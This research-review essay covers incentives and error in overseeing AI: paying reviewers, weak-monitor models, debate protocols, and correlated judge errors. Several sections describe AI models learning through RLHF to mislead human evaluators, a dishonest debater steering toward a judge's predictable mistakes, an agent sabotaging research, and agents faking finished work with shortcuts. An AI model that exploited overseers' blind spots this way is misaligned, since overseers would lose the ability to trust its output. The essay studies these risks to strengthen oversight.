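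Planted tasks cost money in data labelling too, because they produce no new labels. In one of Yin, Su and Li's simplest cases, with a fixed payment of $1 per task and a bonus of $4, the best share of planted tasks is about 20 per cent. In simulations, their method needed roughly 80 per cent less money than the alternatives with survey data, and 70 per cent less with protein data, for equally precise estimates. The simulations used a formula for the reviewers' effort, so the results show what would happen if people responded as the model assumes.

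### When the right answer is late or unknown

A *proper scoring rule* pays an expert for a probability forecast in a way that gives her the highest average pay for stating what she believes. A common version deducts the square of the forecast's error. Suppose a company asks a lawyer how likely a court is to enforce a clause, and pays her

$100 × (1 − (*outcome* − *forecast*)²)

where the outcome is 1 if the court enforces the clause and 0 if it doesn't. If she believes the chance is 70 per cent, honesty pays best:

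| Her forecast | Pay if enforced | Pay if not | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $91 | $51 | $79 |
| 90% | $99 | $19 | $75 |
| 100% | $100 | $0 | $70 |

The rule rewards honest forecasts, but it may not pay enough to make research worthwhile. An expert who would forecast 50 per cent without any research earns $75. Research that leads her to forecast 70 per cent raises her average pay by only $4, so she wouldn't do it if it took $5 worth of effort. The rule is also subject to the contracting paradox. Suppose the company uses it to pay for forecasts of whether the AI's answer is wrong, and a review again costs $5 and catches 80 per cent of errors. To make the review worthwhile, the maximum payment has to be about $71 at an error rate of 10 per cent and $633 at 1 per cent.

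A scoring rule also needs an outcome to score against, and most clauses never reach a court. *Peer prediction* uses another expert's report in place of the outcome. Paying experts just for agreeing would penalize one who notices something subtle. Suppose 5 per cent of clauses have a certain flaw, and each lawyer notices it in 30 per cent of the clauses that have it. A lawyer who has seen the flaw then expects only a 30 per cent chance that a colleague will report it. If agreement pays $100, she would average $30 for reporting the flaw and $70 for keeping quiet.

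Peer prediction turns her report into a forecast of her colleague's. If she reports the flaw, the forecast is a 30 per cent chance that her colleague will report it too, compared with about 1 per cent if she reports nothing. Under the scoring rule above, she now earns more on average by honestly reporting the flaw ($79) than by keeping quiet ($71).

But this holds only if the colleague is honest. If both lawyers always report nothing, each earns almost $100 without reading anything, slightly more than honest lawyers would average. An AI's verdict makes the problem worse, because both lawyers can copy it without coordinating. The company also needs to know how often flaws occur and how often lawyers notice them.

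*Bayesian truth serum*, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, does not require the company to know these numbers. Each expert gives her answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. If 40 per cent of a panel call a clause unenforceable when the typical prediction was 25 per cent, that answer scores ln(40/25) = 0.47. The majority answer scores ln(60/75) = −0.22. A second score rewards accurate predictions. The method needs a fairly large panel, which rules it out for most escalated questions. It can also give a high score to an error that most experts share.

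Peer scoring may be more useful for AI systems than for human experts, because a company can increase an AI's training reward without spending money. Bergemann, Koh and Morris show in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) that peer scoring can produce any outcome the designer wants if AI agents have distinct beliefs about one another and rewards have no upper limit. They treat this as a theoretical benchmark, since it isn't known whether current AI systems have such elaborate beliefs.

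### Paying for a second look

Even when the company can check whether an expert worked carefully, the check may cost more than the work. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem with AI providers, who can save money by secretly using a cheaper model. In an *adaptive contract*, the customer first gets a cheap signal of quality, such as the length of an answer, and pays for a detailed check only when that signal takes certain values.

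The idea also applies to human reviewers. Suppose a careful review costs a lawyer $5 of effort. Her notes look thorough 90 per cent of the time if she was careful and 60 per cent if she wasn't. For $10, the company can find out for certain. It has three simple options:

- Pay $16.67 whenever the notes look thorough and never check. The average cost is $15.
- Check every review and pay $5 if she was careful. The cost is also $15.
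- Pay $12.50 for every review, but check the ones with poor notes and pay nothing if she was careless. The average cost is $13.50.

An even cheaper contract would pay $50 for reviews that look careless but turn out to be careful, and nothing for any others. It would cost the company $6 on average, but it would reward the lawyer for making careful work look careless.

Random checks raise a similar problem. A company could check one review in a thousand and promise the lawyer $5,000 if the check shows the review was careful. Its checking costs would then average one cent per review, and it could lower them further by checking less often and promising more. Saig and colleagues consider two restrictions, either of which would rule this out. Under the first, the company can't commit in advance to how often it will check. Under the second, the payment after a check can't exceed the payment without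 one. The $12.50 contract meets the second restriction, but the $50 contract doesn't.

Adaptive contracts save money only if the cheap signal is informative. In one of their examples, a better model costs the provider $1 and is worth $2 to the customer, but only a $1 check can show which model the provider used, and that uses up the entire gain. They also prove that finding even an approximately optimal contract can be computationally intractable when there are many possible actions and signals.

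### When the company doesn't know what could go wrong

The contracts so far assume that the company knows what an expert might do instead of careful work. Walton and Carroll (2019), in *When are Robust Contracts Linear?*, explain an earlier result by Carroll about *linear contracts*, which pay a fixed share of output, when the company lacks this knowledge. Suppose an expert gets a quarter of whatever he produces, and the company knows of one action that would earn him $1,500 on average. He might have other options, but he will choose one only if it earns him at least as much. The company gets three dollars for every dollar he gets, so it can count on at least $4,500 on average.

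A bonus for reaching a target gives the company a weaker guarantee than a linear contract. Suppose an expert gets $3,000 if output reaches $6,000 and nothing otherwise. He might discover a gamble that produces exactly $6,000 half the time and nothing the other half. He would still average $1,500, but the company would average only $1,500. Carroll proved that no contract gives a company a better worst-case guarantee than a linear one.

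A company that pays a consultant to run a team of AI producers has added a supervisor between itself and the work. Walton and Carroll find that linear contracts are still best if the supervisor knows everything the agent could do, or if she may know more than the company but still plans for the worst. If she knows only what the company knows, another contract may be better. In their model, the company is guaranteed more when it contracts directly with the agent, because the cost of giving a supervisor an incentive outweighs the value of anything more she may know about him.

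*Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that the result assumes no action can seriously harm the company. Suppose the agent on a quarter share can take a gamble that is equally likely to earn the company $40,000 or lose it $1 million. His pay can't go below zero, so he averages $5,000 and takes the gamble. AISI does not want to assume that such actions are impossible when the agent is an AI. It lists as an open problem how to weigh a lower chance of harm against a less useful system.

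### Overseers with interests of their own

A careful, well-informed overseer can still want something slightly different from what the company wants. Bergemann and colleagues treat this as a problem of *mechanism design*, the branch of economics concerned with designing rules for people who have private information and their own interests. Their preliminary draft includes a simple model of scalable oversight in which a weak AI monitors a strong one.

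Only the strong AI sees a certain fact about the world, which is a number between 0 and 1. It must choose a number that matches this fact, but its bias makes it prefer one that is off by a fixed amount. The monitor can measure this bias, perhaps by reading the strong AI's reasoning, but it has a bias of its own. The human's loss is the square of the final error. Bergemann and colleagues compare three powers the human could give the monitor. It could approve or reject the strong AI's involvement, limit the range of numbers the strong AI may choose, or set the strong AI's rewards.

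Suppose the monitor's bias is 0.1 and the strong AI's is either 0 or 0.3. Their formulas give these average losses for the human:

| Monitor's power | Strong AI has no bias | Strong AI has a bias of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject | 0 | 0.090 |
| Limit the range | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| Set the rewards | 0.010 | 0.010 |

A monitor that sets the rewards can correct any bias in the strong AI, but it replaces that bias with its own. The best choice therefore depends on how likely the strong AI is to be biased. Approval is best below about 9 per cent, setting the rewards is best above about 12 per cent, and limiting the range is best in between. The monitor's bias matters even for simple approval. It approves a strong AI whose bias is 0.3, although the human would do slightly better, with a loss of 0.083, by rejecting it and using 0.5 every time.

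The paper also describes a menu of rewards that removes both biases. The monitor reports the strong AI's bias, and the matching reward cancels exactly the reported amount. If the monitor misreports the bias, the reward sometimes leads the strong AI to make an extreme choice that is very bad for the monitor, so the monitor does best by reporting truthfully. The human only needs to know an upper limit on the monitor's bias.

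The guarantee depends on the monitor measuring the strong AI's bias perfectly. In the paper's illustration, the extreme choices are 1.8 and −0.8. If an honest monitor underestimates the bias by 0.05, the strong AI chooses 1.8 in 5 per cent of cases, and the human's average loss is about 0.036. If the monitor made the same mistake while setting the rewards freely, the loss would be about 0.023. The menu also relies on the threat of an extreme action, which in a real deployment could be the kind of severe harm that AISI worries about.

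A human consultant could take the monitor's place in this model. For example, the consultant might be a lawyer who prefers more caution than her client does. If the AI were usually sound, it would be safer to give her the power to approve its work. If it were not, it would be more useful to give her a say in its training.

### Evidence on pay

Most results on contracts come from economic models and theorems. Few experiments on pay concern people who oversee AI. Yin, Su and Li cite a 2009 study by Mason and Watts as evidence that money and bonuses can increase how many people take part in online work and how much they do. The effect on quality is less certain and depends on how the task is designed.

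The experiments with recruiters and with confident AI predictions are closer to oversight, but their findings are about how people respond to the AI, not to different kinds of pay. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, an accuracy bonus had no significant effect, but the bonus depended on an AI that imitated the participants, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of paying for each error found.

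A legal department could get better evidence by planting errors in some of its old contracts, randomly assigning reviewers to hourly pay or a bonus for each catch, and comparing how many errors each group finds and how many false alarms it raises. It would also have to vary the share of contracts with errors, because the contracting paradox predicts that a fixed bonus will stop working as errors become rare.

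## What happens when the experts are wrong

Good pay can make an expert more careful, but it can't correct her false beliefs. The damage a mistaken belief does depends on whether other experts share it. A *random error* is one that a second expert probably wouldn't make. A *systematic error* is one that experts predictably share, for example because they all learned the same outdated rule about penalty clauses.

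### Why more experts may not help

Suppose each lawyer answers 90 per cent of questions correctly. If their mistakes are independent, the majority answer among five lawyers is right 99 per cent of the time. Now suppose that all the lawyers get the same 5 per cent of questions wrong, and only the other half of each lawyer's mistakes are independent.

| Lawyers voting | Majority wrong, all mistakes independent | Majority wrong, half of mistakes shared |
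|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| 15 | 0.003% | 5.0% |

However many lawyers vote, the error rate in the last column never falls below 5 per cent.

Each lawyer is 90 per cent accurate in both columns, so a legal department can't use individual scores to work out which column describes its lawyers. It has to check how often two lawyers get the same question wrong. Two lawyers answering 1,000 old questions would both be wrong on about 10 if their mistakes were independent, and on about 53 with the shared mistakes in this example. The answer key has to come from outside the group, for instance from court rulings. If the overlap is large, the department should ask somebody with different training instead of adding another lawyer with the same training.

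### Training on an expert's approval

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, expect experts' random mistakes to average out during training, so they worry only about systematic ones. Training can make these a much larger problem than the expert's original error rate suggests. Suppose an AI producer answers 80 per cent of questions correctly, and a lawyer approves all of those answers. At first, only one in twenty of its wrong answers is convincing enough for her to approve. She therefore approves 81 per cent of its answers, and about 1 per cent of those are wrong. Training on her verdicts can't teach the producer facts it has no way to learn, but it can teach it to write convincing answers. If all its wrong answers become convincing, she approves everything, and 20 per cent of what she approves is wrong.

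*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that this pressure concentrates an AI's mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. It also predicts that AI mistakes will differ from human ones. If so, a partner's sense of where juniors usually go wrong would be a poor guide to the AI's mistakes.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported this pattern in two small models of the time. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to score well with a reward model that predicts people's judgments. One model answered questions about stories and argued for its answers. The other wrote short programs and was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that people checking programs mostly wrote a few simple tests. For outputs from before and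 after the training, 35 people hired online had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

| Task and source of reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
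| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the models were correct. The judges earned more for correct verdicts and spent at least as long on the trained models' work, so the judges' carelessness doesn't explain the result. The trained story model invented more believable evidence and contradicted itself less. After training, the wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote.

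In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast doubt on the size of the effect. They found that the training code had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the story at all, so it had no way to reward answers for being right. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly. According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen and colleagues considered the limited information a deliberate part of the design, since human evaluators also work with limited information.

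Chandna and colleagues re-ran one of the three settings with the full stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas in the original it had stayed at around 50. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, it learned little, although its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or test the other two settings, but they found that the original code had also shortened around a third of the programming problems. The 2024 figures are therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. Chandna and colleagues still accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on users' ratings.

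An operator can detect the problem by tracking approval and accuracy separately on questions with known answers. If approval rises during training and accuracy doesn't, the model is probably learning to persuade. The re-run suggests giving both the model and whoever rewards it the documents they need to tell right answers from wrong ones. Wen and colleagues also found that a model trained on actual correctness misled people far less often, but such training is possible only where somebody already knows the right answers.

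### Steering a debate towards the mistake

Debate gives a dishonest AI a more direct way to use an expert's mistakes. In the earlier dispute over 1,024 deliveries, two AIs narrowed their disagreement to a single delivery, and a lawyer decided the whole case by judging that one. Suppose she would misjudge 1 per cent of deliveries. If the delivery were picked at random, she would decide 1 per cent of cases wrongly. But a dishonest proposer chooses where to put its false figure, so it can win by putting it in any one of the roughly ten deliveries she would misjudge.

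| Share of deliveries she would misjudge | Wrong verdicts if chance picks the delivery | Disputes with at least one delivery she would misjudge |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 64% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 10% |

The last column shows the share of cases that a debater who could perfectly predict the lawyer's mistakes might win dishonestly, assuming that the misjudged deliveries are scattered at random among the disputes. An honest challenger can't lead the debate away from the false figure, because that figure is the only thing the two AIs disagree about. A dishonest challenger can also exploit the lawyer's mistakes, by objecting to a correct figure that she would wrongly reject.

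A debater can exploit only the mistakes it can predict. If the lawyer misreads a date because she is tired, neither AI could have planned for it. But if she wrongly believes that dock strikes never excuse a late delivery, a debater can use that belief in every dispute involving a strike. She could be right about 99 per cent of ordinary questions and still decide most of her debates wrongly.

A department should watch for changes in the kind of question that reaches the judge. If dock strikes make up 1 per cent of its ordinary questions but 30 per cent of the questions at the end of its debates, the AIs may have found a weakness. But strikes may just be hard to judge, so the department should have a slower and better-informed panel answer a sample of those questions again.

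### A protocol that expects mistakes

In May 2025 Geoffrey Irving, one of the researchers who first proposed debate, suggested a way for its rules to account for human error. His proposal, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, assumes that people are wrong on at most a small share *ε* of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. Designers have to deal separately with topics on which they know people are unreliable.

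The challenger gets a new power under this proposal. It chooses a rule *R* that marks certain questions as unreliable. Whenever the debate asks a human one of the marked questions, the challenger may replace the answer with whatever it likes. It can't mark too many, because the rule must satisfy

Pr(*R* marks *x*) ≤ *ε*

for a question *x* drawn from some agreed distribution *μ*. If both AIs have unlimited computing power, the proposer can win only with an argument that survives wrong answers to any *ε* share of the questions.

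For example, suppose *μ* consists of 1,000 equally likely questions and *ε* is 1 per cent, so the challenger can mark ten. The proposer loses if its argument needs five particular answers to be right, because the challenger has to mark only one of them. It wins if it has eleven separate arguments, each sufficient by itself and resting on a different question, because the challenger can't mark all eleven questions.

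One difficulty is choosing *μ*, which could be the mix of questions that people normally get or the mix that trained debaters end up asking. Even if people are wrong on only 1 per cent of ordinary questions, the debaters might ask only questions from that 1 per cent. The operator can measure the debaters' mix by watching the trained AIs, but it still has to assume that people answer nearly all of those questions correctly.

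A reader pointed out a further problem, using the example of a debate about whether a particular computer program ever stops running. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of the questions about all programs, so the challenger can mark every relevant one. The same could happen with contracts. If a department answers 100,000 questions a year, an *ε* of 1 per cent lets the challenger mark 1,000. That is probably more than the number that bear on any one agreement, so almost no true claim about that agreement would survive.

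The marking rule is also far too large for the challenger to write out. Irving's solution is to freeze a copy of the challenger after it has seen the main question. The copy then answers whether it would mark each question that comes up in the debate, and is reset every time so that it can't adjust its answers. Sampling from *μ* shows whether the copy marks too much. If it marked none of 300 sampled questions, the operator could be about 95 per cent confident that it marks less than 1 per cent. But the copy has to work out in advance which questions to mark, which could be very hard. Irving did not know how to let it decide gradually, because the same questions can come up in different branches of an argument. It was also unclear how well the method would work for AIs with limited computing power, which can take account only of errors simple enough to describe.

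It is also unclear how to choose *ε* when there is no answer key. The discussion of the proposal contains two suggestions. An organisation could give a sample of questions to larger, more skilled teams with more time, and count how often their answers differ from the usual ones. It could also raise *ε* until the system stops being useful, then lower it a little. The second method is practical, but it sets *ε* by how large an allowance the system can tolerate and remain useful, rather than by how often the experts are wrong.

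### A low error rate and a single disaster

Buhl and colleagues outline the *safety case* a developer would need to make before relying on debate. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The system they consider is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. It works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours at a time and sends back a paper, and then the company resets the datacentre. The main fear is that the agent will sabotage the research, for example by falsifying results.

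In Buhl and colleagues' argument, a model that predicts human verdicts stands in for the judges, so the developer has to show both that people's systematic errors are limited and that the model doesn't add too many of its own. The developer could compare people's verdicts with known answers in a field such as mathematics, but people might do worse on questions where nobody can check the answers. Nobody yet knows how low the error rate has to be. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the case. They suggest giving judges better tools, choosing the number and type of judges more carefully, and letting debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased.

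The company would also run several debates about each finished paper and use the paper only if it passed all of them. If each debate independently let a false paper through 10 per cent of the time, only one false paper in 100,000 would pass five debates. But five debates would be no better than one if the paper exploited a belief that all the judges shared.

Even if all of this works, debate training only limits how often the agent takes bad actions. Whether that is enough depends on how many bad actions it takes to cause a disaster. If an agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being bad, 63 per cent of runs contain at least one bad action and about 0.4 per cent contain five or more. An agent could also keep the same average by behaving perfectly in 199 runs and taking 200 bad actions in the next. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that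 each bad action does as much harm as it could, and rely on the resets to stop the agent from coordinating bad actions across runs.

A setting is *low-stakes* if the largest loss from one decision, multiplied by the number of decisions before the next retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. A company that can lose at most $50,000 on a clause and retrains its system after every 100 clauses risks up to $5 million between retrainings. A multinational might accept that risk, but a loss that size could bankrupt a small supplier. In a high-stakes setting, such as one where an agent could sign away the company's main patent, a single mistake could do serious damage before retraining can correct the system.

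The average error rate doesn't reveal this danger, so an operator has to list what the system can do and ask how much harm the worst single use of each permission would cause. The most dependable remedy is to limit those permissions, for instance by requiring a person's signature above a certain sum, because that doesn't depend on error rates being as low as people think. Buhl and colleagues hope to extend their approach to high-stakes settings, partly by debating many possible actions before the agent takes one, but say they are far from confident that it will work. They also don't consider the low-stakes argument strong with current techniques.

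### AI assistants with the same blind spots

AI systems can help compensate for human error by assisting the expert or checking the producer, but, as in the earlier example of two models, they miss any mistakes they share. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. For yes-or-no questions, the simplest form of their measure is

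*κ* = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp)

where *c*_obs is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and *c*_exp is the share expected by chance. Two models with 90 per cent accuracy would match on 82 per cent of questions by chance. If they actually match on 91 per cent, *κ* is 0.5, and more than half of each model's mistakes are also the other's.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others and found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. One Qwen judge rated a smaller Qwen model 71 per cent correct and a Llama model 67 per cent, although the Llama model had scored 51 per cent on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Qwen model 41 per cent. The preference remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. They also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more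 similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. These measurements all come from multiple-choice questions, and they show a correlation but don't establish its cause.

Studies disagree on how much it helps to use models from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantially more overlap between models from the same developer. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found only a small difference, with an average correlation of about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families. In that study, each of the three most similar pairs consisted of models from different families. The two studies measured overlap differently, which may explain part of the disagreement.

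A simple formula converts such correlations into an effective number of judges. If *n* equally good judges have an average correlation of *r* between their errors, they carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than five. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. In up to 28 per cent of their comparisons between two systems, one system looked significantly better only because the analysis ignored the shared errors.

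Legal questions show the same pattern. In a benchmark of Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. Yet for 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right. A correct answer from only one model would lose the vote, but a lawyer who saw it might recognise that it was right.

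Using models from different developers fixes mistakes that are peculiar to one model. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that agreement among models from different families did better than a single model checking the work on all seven benchmarks when DeepSeek-V3.2 produced the answers. Agreement also beat asking the same model repeatedly wherever there was much room to improve, by 20 points on one set of competition mathematics problems and by 3.3 points on a broad test of knowledge. There was no gain on mistakes that all the models shared. A company that relies on one model to check itself can therefore expect to gain from adding models from other developers, but their agreement doesn't prove that an answer is right.

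The warning sign is assistants agreeing on answers that audits later find to be wrong. A company should choose assistants with low measured overlap with the producer, because a different brand name is a poor guide to this. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing voting methods on trusted examples first, because the best method depends on whether most judges share the errors or only a few do. More elaborate voting alone helps little. In one test in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, giving more accurate judges more weight closed less than 1 per cent of the gap between the panel and a panel of independent judges. Debate and recursive reward modelling do not yet solve this problem well either, according to *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, because neither has a good way to combine pieces of evidence that may all be wrong for the same reason.

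### People who watch agents all day

The work itself can also change an expert's error rate. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing AI agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires. It describes *approval fatigue*, in which people approving one request after another stop paying close attention. It also cites research in which experienced software developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The paper reviews existing research and self-reports, some from before agents existed, so it doesn't measure the size of these effects.

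*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) reports on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. Agents sometimes appeared to have finished a task, but closer review showed that they had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. A scientist who saw only the result might have accepted it. Passi and Singh conclude that overseers need to understand the system, see what it does, be able to control it and have time to step in. A pause button provides only part of that control. Passi and Singh also expect people to become complacent with a very reliable agent, as the recruiters with high-quality AI did. The evidence is qualitative and comes from a laboratory where checking is part of the job, so offices with less time for checking could do worse.

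Experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent who approved fewer steps also interrupted it more often, so less frequent approval isn't necessarily a sign of fatigue. A falling correction rate is also ambiguous. Suppose a lawyer overturned 8 per cent of an AI's answers in January and 4 per cent in June. The AI may have improved, or she may be missing more errors. If she caught 40 of 50 planted errors in January and 20 of 50 in June, the second explanation is much more likely.

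Mitchell and colleagues list other signs, such as review times that fall while approval stays constant, or reviewers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. They warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may learn to game it. For example, a lawyer who knows that her employer times her reviews can leave a document open without reading it.

Mitchell and colleagues' remedies for fatigue include compulsory breaks, rotation between tasks and grouping related actions into one review, but they don't test any of these with people who oversee agents. To reduce deference, they suggest that the expert record her own view before she sees the AI's. The evidence for this is better, since raters in Google DeepMind's experiment relied too much on verdicts they could see. But Mitchell and colleagues note that users may dislike systems designed to make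 them rely less on AI.

A tired reviewer's mistakes can also affect the next producer if the company trains it on her approvals. If she has been approving anything that reads smoothly, the producer will learn to write smoothly, whether or not its work is correct. Before reusing approvals as training data, a company should check a sample of them against verdicts that a rested reviewer reached independently.

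Loss of skill is harder to notice, because the AI's help hides it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that experts regularly do the underlying work without AI. A law firm could give each consultant a few old questions a month to answer unaided, and record which ones she gets wrong. If her mistakes increasingly match the AI's, she has become a worse check on it, even if her score hasn't changed.
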